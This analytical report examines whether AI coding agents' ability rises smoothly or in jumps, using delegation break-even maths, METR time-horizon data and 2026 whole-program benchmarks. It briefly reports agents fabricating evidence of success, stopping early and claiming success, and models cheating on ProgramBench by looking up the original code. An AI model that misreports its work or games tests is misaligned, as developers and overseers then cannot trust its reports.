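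If programming consists of thousands of narrow skills that models learn at different times, overall ability can rise smoothly even when models learn each skill suddenly. Overall ability would jump only if many skills depended on one missing ability, or if a task failed whenever any one of the skills was missing. The second condition is worrying for forecasters because running a payment system for five years may be such a task.

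Ability can also build up unseen in coding models. Before it is trained as an agent, a base model solves almost none of the tasks on standard agent benchmarks, largely because it can't operate the tools. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) identified the exact edits that made the tests pass in successful runs by strong agents, then measured how much probability ten base models gave to those edits. Ranking the models by this measure nearly reproduced their order as finished agents, with a correlation of 0.964, where 1 means the same order. The near-zero benchmark scores had therefore hidden real differences between the models. However, the method only ranks models and doesn't predict when one will start to succeed.

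Partial credit is better for following progress, but an all-or-nothing score can still be the right one for deciding whether to ship a product. A program that passes 95% of its tests may be worthless to its users if the other 5% cover taking payments.

### When handing over a task begins to pay

A developer who gives a task to an agent spends some time *b* on briefing it and some time *c* on checking the result. If the work fails the check, the developer does the task by hand, which takes time *T*. With a success rate of *p*, delegating costs *b* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* on average, against *T* for doing the task by hand from the start. So delegating pays when

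*p* > (*b* + *c*)/*T*

The right-hand side is the *break-even success rate*. Suppose briefing the agent takes 10 minutes, checking its work takes 35, and doing the task by hand would take an hour. The break-even rate is then 45/60, or 75%. A sensible developer would do every such task by hand if the agent succeeded 74% of the time, but delegate every one if it succeeded 76% of the time.

Real tasks have different break-even success rates, and the spread of those rates determines how suddenly the use of agents will change. Imagine a firm with 1,000 recurring tasks that each take an hour by hand. Break-even is below 70% for 100 of them, between 70% and 80% for 600, and above 80% for the rest. If agents' success rate rises from 60% to 70%, the firm delegates at most 100 more tasks. An equal improvement, from 70% to 80%, then adds 600 and brings the total from 100 to 700.

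The savings rise much less, because delegating a task at its break-even rate saves nothing. If the break-even rates for the 600 tasks are spread evenly between 70% and 80%, agents that succeed 80% of the time save an average of only three minutes per task, or 30 hours out of the 1,000 that all the firm's tasks would take by hand. A surge in use is therefore poor evidence of a surge in output, even before bottlenecks elsewhere in software production limit the gains.

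Use can also surge without agents succeeding more often. If better tests cut checking from 35 minutes to 20, the break-even success rate falls from 75% to 50%, and an agent that has succeeded 60% of the time all along becomes worth using. Partial work from failed attempts may also help. If it halves the time needed to finish by hand, the break-even rate falls to 50% even when checking still takes 35 minutes.

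The calculation optimistically assumes that checking catches every failure. In the runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied, agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failures, usually after the run could no longer be saved. Zeng and colleagues also found newer agents stopping early and reporting success after checking their work only against their own expectations. As long as agents do this, a developer can't save time by trusting an agent's report of success. Where an undetected mistake is expensive, the calculation also has to include its expected cost, which raises the break-even rate.

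A small reduction in errors can push a long task past break-even. If the risk of error is the same at every step, cutting an agent's error rate on the 200-step task from 0.16% to 0.13% per step raises its success rate from 73% to 77%. That crosses the 75% break-even point, which is enough to change how the developer works.

### Releases and the tools around a model

Developers see progress only when a company releases something. If a company's best model improves by one point a month and the company releases a model every six months, customers see no improvement between releases and then a six-point gain in a day. By AI Impacts' measure, this isn't a jump, because six points would also have taken six months at the earlier rate. Christiano expected customers to see steps like this.

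A model also works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, controls its input and handles its errors. Zhao, Li and colleagues ran the same models in three harnesses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19% of tasks in one, 30% in another and 40% in the third, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder stayed between 29% and 31%. So a harness can hold back one model but not another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, argues that success depends increasingly on the harness and less on the model. If that is right, a company could produce a visible jump in performance by improving only the harness.

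New models and better harnesses can also arrive together. A model that is slightly better at recovering from errors benefits more from a harness that shows it those errors. To users, the combined gain seems to come from the new model alone.

### The shift of December 2025

Many developers say that coding agents improved abruptly at the end of 2025. The most quoted is Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI and later led AI development at Tesla. In October 2025 he dismissed agents as inadequate. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote 80% of his code by hand in November, but that agents did 80% of the work in December. He wrote that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In a post quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), he said that they "basically didn't work before December and basically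 work since".

Other programmers noticed the change too. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. In the same article, Willison describes models getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". By his account, the models crossed a threshold through gradual improvement rather than an abrupt advance.

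The release schedule explains much of the timing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at about the same time. *November Inflection* adds that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models. A holiday can lead thousands of developers to change their habits in the same fortnight, without any change in the models' ability.

Karpathy's account of what changed is consistent with compounding errors. He credited the change to higher quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity, which an agent needs to avoid errors or recover from them. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives his example of a dashboard for analysing video. An agent built it in 30 minutes from a plain English description, solving problems along the way. He said the ​same job would have taken him a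 whole weekend three months earlier. A modest fall in the error rate could make a job of that length feasible while hardly affecting one-line suggestions.

The break-even rate best explains how far Karpathy's habits moved. For his share of agent-written code to go from 20% to 80%, many of his tasks must have had break-even rates just above the old agents' success rates, but agents need not have become four times as good. Karpathy also began projects that had not been worth the effort before. Suppose a tool is worth two hours of his time but would take 16 hours to build by hand. He would never build it himself, so if the agent fails, he loses only the time spent briefing it and checking its work. If that takes 45 minutes, he should try whenever the agent's chance of success is above about 38% (45 minutes divided by 120). Such projects raise the share of code that agents write without replacing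 code he would have written himself.

All-or-nothing scoring also contributes to the apparent jump, since Karpathy's verdict has only two grades, "didn't work" and "work". But he still had to check the agents' work, because they made subtle conceptual mistakes that he compared to those of "sloppy junior developers".

Together, these mechanisms could produce everything developers reported without any break in the models' rate of improvement, but they don't rule one out. Karpathy had tried agents and rejected them only weeks earlier, so he wasn't just catching up on a year of progress he had ignored. But one person's share of agent-written code in two successive months can't show whether the success rate rose by three points or thirty. People whose work has changed dramatically are also more likely to write about it.

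### Telling a real jump from an apparent one

The first check is whether the jump still appears under a different scoring method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones where possible, separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the instructions, and looking for measurements inside the model that change before the visible results do. For a coding agent, a continuous score might be the share of requirements met or the minutes an expert needs to fix the work. The test also needs enough tasks to distinguish a success rate of 0.2% from zero.

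Researchers then have to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. For December 2025, this would mean running Opus 4.5 and its predecessor in both the November version of Claude Code and an earlier one, on the same tasks and with the same budget. If the new model did much better than the old one in both versions, the gain came from the model. If both models did much better in the newer version, it came from the harness. If the only large improvement was with the new model in the newer version, it came from the combination. Dates matter too, because a company may have had a model for months before releasing it.

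Even with a smooth underlying measure, identifying a jump requires a comparison with the earlier trend. If an agent's error rate per step has been halving every six months, a fall from 0.5% to 0.25% in the next six months is on trend. Users would still notice the difference, because success on the 200-step task would rise from 37% to 61%, assuming an error is equally likely at every step. If the error rate instead falls from 1% to 0.1% in six months, success rises from 13% to 82%. That tenfold fall would have taken about 20 months at the old pace, so the agent has made a real jump and is about 14 months ahead of the trend.

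## Has measured coding ability risen smoothly or in steps?

To tell a jump from steady progress, researchers have to measure models of very different ability in the same way over several years. Few tests stay useful that long, because weak models score close to zero, strong ones soon score close to 100%, and a test can rank only the models in between. The best-known long series for coding comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It tracks models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a human expert.

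### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt can't dominate. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. The tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours.

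Each model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results. With its formula slightly rearranged, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). A model with a 50% horizon of four hours therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour if *β* is 1, but only about 24 minutes if *β* is 0.6. Doubling a task's length always divides the odds of success by the same factor, whether the increase is from 10 to 20 minutes or from 10 to 20 hours.

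The horizon measures how hard a task an AI can complete, though people often take it to be the time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often need much less time.

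### From seven months per doubling to about four

METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. It also fitted better than a hyperbola, which would have meant that the doubling time was shrinking.

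In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The doubling time measured from 2019 barely changed, at 196.5 days. Measured from 2023, it fell from 165.3 days on the old tasks to 130.8 on the new ones, and measured from 2024 it was 88.6 days. Part of this change came from the tasks, because the same models scored differently on the new set. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper.

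Horizons grew fastest between 2024 and 2025. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and fourteen months later GPT-4o's was still only about 5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reached 60 minutes in February 2025, a twelvefold rise in nine months, or a doubling every 80 days.

Some of that surge may come from the measuring scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do the three-minute tasks can also do many of the half-hour ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model within this range would look like a large jump in its time horizon.

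But growth stayed fast above it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 nine months later, a doubling time of 113 days. So the flat stretch may exaggerate the 2024 burst, but it can't explain the faster pace that followed.

### Testing one step for a jump

The most striking step in the series came between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about 75 days later, in February 2026. METR first estimated the older model's 50% time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, and later at 5 hours 20 minutes on an enlarged task set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6. It also describes a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about 20% until METR corrected it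 in March.

Going from 5 hours to 12 takes 1.26 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would take 165 days, but it took 75. By AI Impacts' measure, Opus 4.6 was therefore a jump of 90 days. The jump is 173 days if the baseline is the slower trend since 2019, and 37 days if it is the faster trend since 2024.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is much less certain than these calculations suggest. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR researcher David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The table changes only the figure for Opus 4.6, keeping Opus 4.5 at five hours and the trend at 131 days per doubling.

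| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings since Opus 4.5 | Progress at the earlier rate | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (all tasks) | 1.26 | 165 days | 90 days |
| 7 hours 11 minutes (unpublished tasks only) | 0.52 | 68 days | none |
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 0.08 | 11 days | none |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 3.72 | 487 days | 412 days |

The last two rows overstate the uncertainty in comparing the two models. The interval allows for the possibility that METR could have drawn an entirely different set of tasks, but both models attempted the same tasks, and those that suit one model will often suit the other.

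The results on unpublished tasks are stronger evidence against a jump. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, and the jump disappears. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few problems in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that involve making something run faster or score better. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on published tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers, so the gain was probably real. But it was narrow, and whether it counts as a jump in coding ability depends on a handful of similar tasks.

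OpenAI's o3 had made a similar jump earlier, in April 2025. Its horizon was 121 minutes, twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 51 days before. At the trend rate of 131 days per doubling, o3 was about 80 days early. Over the next seven months, up to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled only every 158 days, and roughly half of that lead disappeared. Leads of two or three months are to be expected when measurements are noisy and releases irregular. A change of harness alone raised METR's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks from 122 to 164 minutes, the equivalent of 56 days of progress.

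### When the tasks run out

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of its tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR now warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports the central figure in METR's data as 17.4 hours. If that is right, the model was on trend, because the rise from 12 hours equals 70 days of progress at the trend rate and took about two months. If the true figure was 55 hours, the rise equals 287 days of progress at that rate.

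A test can hide a jump in ability once its tasks become too easy to tell strong models apart, a problem called saturation. Suppose one model completes half of all 40-hour tasks and another completes half of all 400-hour tasks. None of METR's tasks in this set is longer than 30 hours, so both models would pass nearly all of them, and the tenfold difference in ability might hardly affect the results.

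Saturation can also produce a jump in the measured horizon without a jump in ability. When there are few long tasks, success on one or two more of them moves the horizon by hours, as RE-Bench did for Opus 4.6. Easy tasks can distort the estimate too. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, and a gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task length when there are few long tasks to constrain it. A new model that stopped making these mistakes could therefore appear worse at long tasks than its predecessor.

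The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. The largest values in a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated. This inflates the measured time horizons of the strongest models most. METR's rough correction would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR warns against relying on those numbers.

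METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. This is some evidence that saturation had not hidden a lasting break in the trend.

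A few days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised horizons by 28–47%.

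The slope of the trend is much better established than any single point on it. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope, and it cancels out when one model is compared with the next. An error confined to the longest tasks doesn't cancel out, and it could look like a jump. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which the available data can't test, that METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled people. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the trend look slower than it is.

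### A jump or a steeper slope?

Malo and colleagues checked how well the earlier trend predicted later models. They fitted a line to the leading models released in 2023 and 2024, extended it, and compared it with the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards. All eight were above the line, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times the prediction.

This could reflect a single jump in early 2025 followed by a return to the old pace, or a steeper slope. After a single jump, every later model would be above the line by about the same factor, whereas with a steeper slope the factor would keep growing. The median alone can't distinguish these, but METR's estimates favour a steeper slope. Between o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every 115 days, compared with 196.5 days over the long run. The 2023–2024 line was also easy to beat, because it covers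 the fourteen months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when the horizon barely grew.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, a broader measure, supports the same conclusion. It combines many tests into one scale because, as the group's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains, a single test can compare models only while they score somewhere in the middle. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in the index and several other measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and the pace of progress on the index roughly doubled.

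Index points have no obvious meaning, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A horizon that doubles every 131 days would then mean a gain of about 14 points a year. Mythos Preview caused alarm when METR published its time horizon, but Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was not far off the index's trend.

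The dispute over Mythos shows that the choice of models can make gradual progress look like a step. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), for which it had unusual access to the company, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading no longer fits once METR's data on unreleased models are added, and the trend looks like a steeper slope. Christiano had expected this difference between how progress looks from outside a company and from inside.

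Outsiders can't check the conclusion that the pace doubled, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam adds that Anthropic spent part of this period catching up with its rivals, which can speed up one company without speeding up the whole field. More spending may also explain much of the gain.

FrontierSWE, a newer coding test, leaves more room for improvement. In the October 2026 results that Malo and colleagues report, the best average score among recent Gemini, Grok and open-weight models (which anyone can download) was 65.5, with all models run in the same harness. But these models scored close together, and one round of results can't show a trend. The test will become useful for detecting jumps once several generations of models have been tested on it.

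The price of a given level of coding ability has changed faster than any of these measures. On Aider, an older coding test, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the exercises cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, a 39-fold fall in eight months. This fall could suddenly make an existing ability worth using, although it didn't raise the best score a model could achieve.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to all such comparisons in *General capability*. To call one advance bigger than another, researchers need a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes illustrates the problem. Expressing jumps in days of earlier progress helps a little, because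 it makes hours and index points comparable. But a different scale would also change the shape of the earlier trend, and therefore the size of the jump. It is therefore reassuring that METR's and Epoch's scales, which were built in different ways, both show progress speeding up in about 2024.

### A forecast that lasted a month

On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted what the 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. With ten months of the year left, Cotra called her forecast "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had completed 14 at least once but only four reliably.

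Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from choosing the wrong slope, so it is weak evidence of a jump. She started from the long-run trend, which takes a five-hour horizon in November 2025 to about 20 hours by the end of 2026, and added a little in case progress had sped up. The trend since 2023 gives about 42 hours, slightly above the top of her range. A forecaster who trusted the recent data would have had little reason to be surprised by a 12-hour horizon in February.

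Cotra's revised guess was that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Reaching 100 hours from Opus 4.5's horizon would require a doubling about every 93 days. METR had measured a similar doubling time of 88.6 days since 2024, so even this large increase would not require a break from the recent trend.

Cotra also described how the measure itself could rise sharply. A project that would take one person a month is much easier to divide among a team, as normally happens, than a one-hour debugging job, in which each action depends on the result of the one before. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces of work, groups of them, some acting as managers and others as staff, might be able to complete far larger projects. The horizon, counted as one person's working time, would then jump even though no single agent had become much more capable. Cotra doubts that this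 will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

### Reliable work and untidy work

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and few employers would keep a programmer who failed half the time. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon of Mythos Preview drops from 17.4 hours to 3.1. METR's first paper found much the same growth at both levels, with 80% horizons about a fifth as long. Marcus's objection therefore affects estimates of how capable AI is more than whether its ability rose smoothly. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that agents could reliably complete coding tasks of about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier.

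Nobody has a comparable series for the reliability that a payment system needs. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked. METR expects the 99% trend to resemble the others, but current tests could miss a jump in near-perfect reliability.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists some differences, most of which METR had itself acknowledged: a computer marks every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's first paper. If messiness always shortened the horizon by the same factor, the trend would have the same shape. But companies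 improve their models largely by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, so ability on tidy tasks may be improving faster than ability on messy ones. Epoch AI gives the same warning about the acceleration it found. In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work. In one breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

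METR's formula converts these percentages into rough horizons if we treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That is only slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023, although the horizons are far shorter than those on METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because each month has only two data points and both 80% figures are far outside the range of the data.

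Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the company data, estimating an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for badly posed tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap comes from how task length is defined, because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, agents will have a fair chance of completing ever larger pieces of real work, but the jobs a developer can hand over without much worry will stay short.

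## How close is AI to building a complete software product unaided?

METR bases its time horizons on tasks that an expert could finish in seconds to a few days. Several tests published in 2026 instead require models to build a whole program. The best models can now usually build a small or medium-sized program when someone has already specified exactly what it must do. Nobody has shown that they can also work out what to build, or maintain the program for years.

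### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

A finished program is a very precise specification, because anyone unsure what a new version should do can run the old one. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test whether AI agents can rebuild 200 open-source programs without the source code. An agent gets the manual and the compiled program, which it can run but not read. It has to write new source code that behaves the same way, in any language and without the internet. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, then compare the copy with the original. The programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite, and the median has about 8,600 lines of code.

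In the first results, from 6 May 2026, none of the nine models fully rebuilt a single program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. By 11 May, the test's leaderboard, ProgramBench (2026), listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with one program finished and another 26 nearly finished. Lieret (2026) adds in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that the model finished it at two settings of reasoning effort, once in C and once in Python. These scores are seven months old, so they don't show what Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

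Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test developed with METR, uses the same idea with 25 programs but gives the agent more help finding its mistakes. The agent can score its work against about two thirds of the tests while writing the program. The rest stay hidden so it can't pass by memorising answers. The agent solves a task only if its program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test.

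The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports the original results, in which Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. In the best-known case, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. Strictly speaking, the rebuild was a failure, because even the best copies failed one of 2,001 tests, on an obscure command for editing dates.

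Overall, at least one attempt was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and the best attempt passed over 99% of the tests for four more (quoted in Clark, 2026). No model solved the largest tasks. A single attempt at one of them ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

Epoch AI now keeps a harder leaderboard that drops the small programs. Agents rebuild each of the remaining 15 programs twice, usually once in Go and once in the much rarer language Ada, with up to seven days per attempt. Those scores are not directly comparable with the 56%.

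### Building from a written specification

Clients rarely have a working copy of the product they want, so other tests start from a written specification. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent an empty folder and a specification, typically about 17,000 characters long. Its 186 projects cover 11 programming languages. Each project is modelled on a real one, and the median original has about 7,400 lines of code. The agent has four hours to write software that installs in a fresh environment and passes every hidden test. Success rates across 13 models ranged from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.

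Earlier tests of this kind had reported success rates near zero, and Ding and colleagues suspected that some of the failures were caused by faults in the tests themselves. If a hidden test requires something the specification doesn't mention, even a perfect programmer will fail it. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that models kept failing in an older benchmark. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. They repeatedly searched E2E-SWE for such faults and repaired them. In a final check of 744 attempts, an AI judge blamed the task for at least one failed test in 29. Ignoring those tests would have turned only 16 failed attempts into successes.

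*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 17 software projects, with a two-hour limit for each. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 15 of them. It took about 15 minutes and cost less than $5 per project on average. On the two projects it failed, its code passed 505 of 507 hidden tests and 308 of 320.

Near misses were also common further down the table. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, 172 of 306 attempts failed. Of the 121 failed attempts that the hidden tests fully graded, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests. The other 51 failures were not fully graded, mostly because they ran out of time or ended without submitting anything.

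How much a near miss matters depends on the product. The two tests GPT-6 Astra failed were for a program that converts a common file format, and most users might never notice the fault. The 12 failed tests were for navigation software, where a small mistake could put a vehicle in the wrong place. No combination of model and harness solved that project.

Businesses more often want web applications, which need a user interface, a server and a database. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) tests how well models build these from scratch. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%, taking about 35 minutes and $22 per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon also scored above 80%, so the test may soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

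### Why similar tests give such different scores

GPT-5.5 took three of these tests and scored 0.5%, 44% and 46%. Since it was the same model each time, most of the difference must come from the tests and how the researchers ran them. (In the table, a token is a chunk of text, usually a short word or part of one.)

| Test | What the agent gets | Limit per attempt | GPT-5.5 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
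| ProgramBench | The program and its manual | 6 hours, 1,000 steps | 0.5% | 0.5% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) |
| MirrorCode | The program, its manual and most of the tests | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 44% | 56% (Opus 4.7, original results) |
| E2E-SWE | A specification written to match the tests | 4 hours | 46% | 68% (Opus 5, October 2026) |
| Zero2Repo | Product requirements and a list of interfaces | 2 hours | Not tested | 88% (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

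The size of the programs explains little, because the median original program is about as long in ProgramBench as in E2E-SWE. The number of tests probably explains more. All four benchmarks require a perfect score, and a typical ProgramBench program has 770 hidden tests, compared with 38 for a typical E2E-SWE project. If a model's work had a 99.5% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 38 tests 83% of the time but all 770 only 2% of the time. The real effect is smaller, because one missing feature can fail dozens of tests and a single E2E-SWE test may check more functionality, but having more tests still makes a perfect score harder.

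Budgets also differ. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench program, about a sixty-sixth of what it spent on gotree. But the limits can't have been the main obstacle, because Opus 4.7 took an average of 93 steps when it was allowed 1,000, and GPT-5.4 took only 16. Most attempts probably ended because the model submitted its work too early. A generous budget helps only if the agent has evidence that it hasn't finished, such as the failing tests it can see in MirrorCode.

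The specifications also differ in how much detail they give. In ProgramBench, an agent has to discover the details by running the original program with well-chosen inputs. In E2E-SWE, engineers wrote the tests first and the specification afterwards, so that it would contain everything the tests required. That is fair to the models, but few clients could write such a complete specification.

The harness matters here as it did in METR's measurements. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 Zero2Repo projects in Codex and 12 in another harness, OpenCode. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 in OpenCode but only 11 in Claude Code, its maker's own harness. Each figure comes from one attempt per project, so luck accounts for some of the difference. Safety measures can also distort results. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the public version of Claude Fable 5 handed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and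 on ProgramBench it always did so. A Fable 5 score on that test might therefore reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

The tests are harder than ordinary work in one respect. Developers can download open-source programs and build other software partly from existing components, but MirrorCode forbids components written by others. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues let four models use the internet, their AI judges flagged three of the models for cheating on 20% to 36% of programs, mostly for looking up the original code.

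Models may also remember the originals from training, since these tests draw on public code. Yang, Shi and colleagues deliberately took 11 of their 17 projects from well-known software. In their combined results, 51% of attempts at the famous projects succeeded, compared with 31% of attempts at the other six (38% without the navigation software). The famous projects may be easier, so memory needn't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation. Models had rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of it and failed on some that did. In ProgramBench, forcing models to use a different language from the original lowered the scores of two Claude Opus models but raised those of all three GPT models. Memory probably helps, but it can't explain why ProgramBench scores are so low, because its programs are famous too.

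### An operating system in eight days

More than 1,000 Claude Fable 5.2 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days, working on a larger scale than in most of these tests. One of Anthropic's engineers set the task, and the agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), the system has drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, as well as file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. Hindustan Times adds that it has its own core, which runs the machine, and built-in access to Claude.

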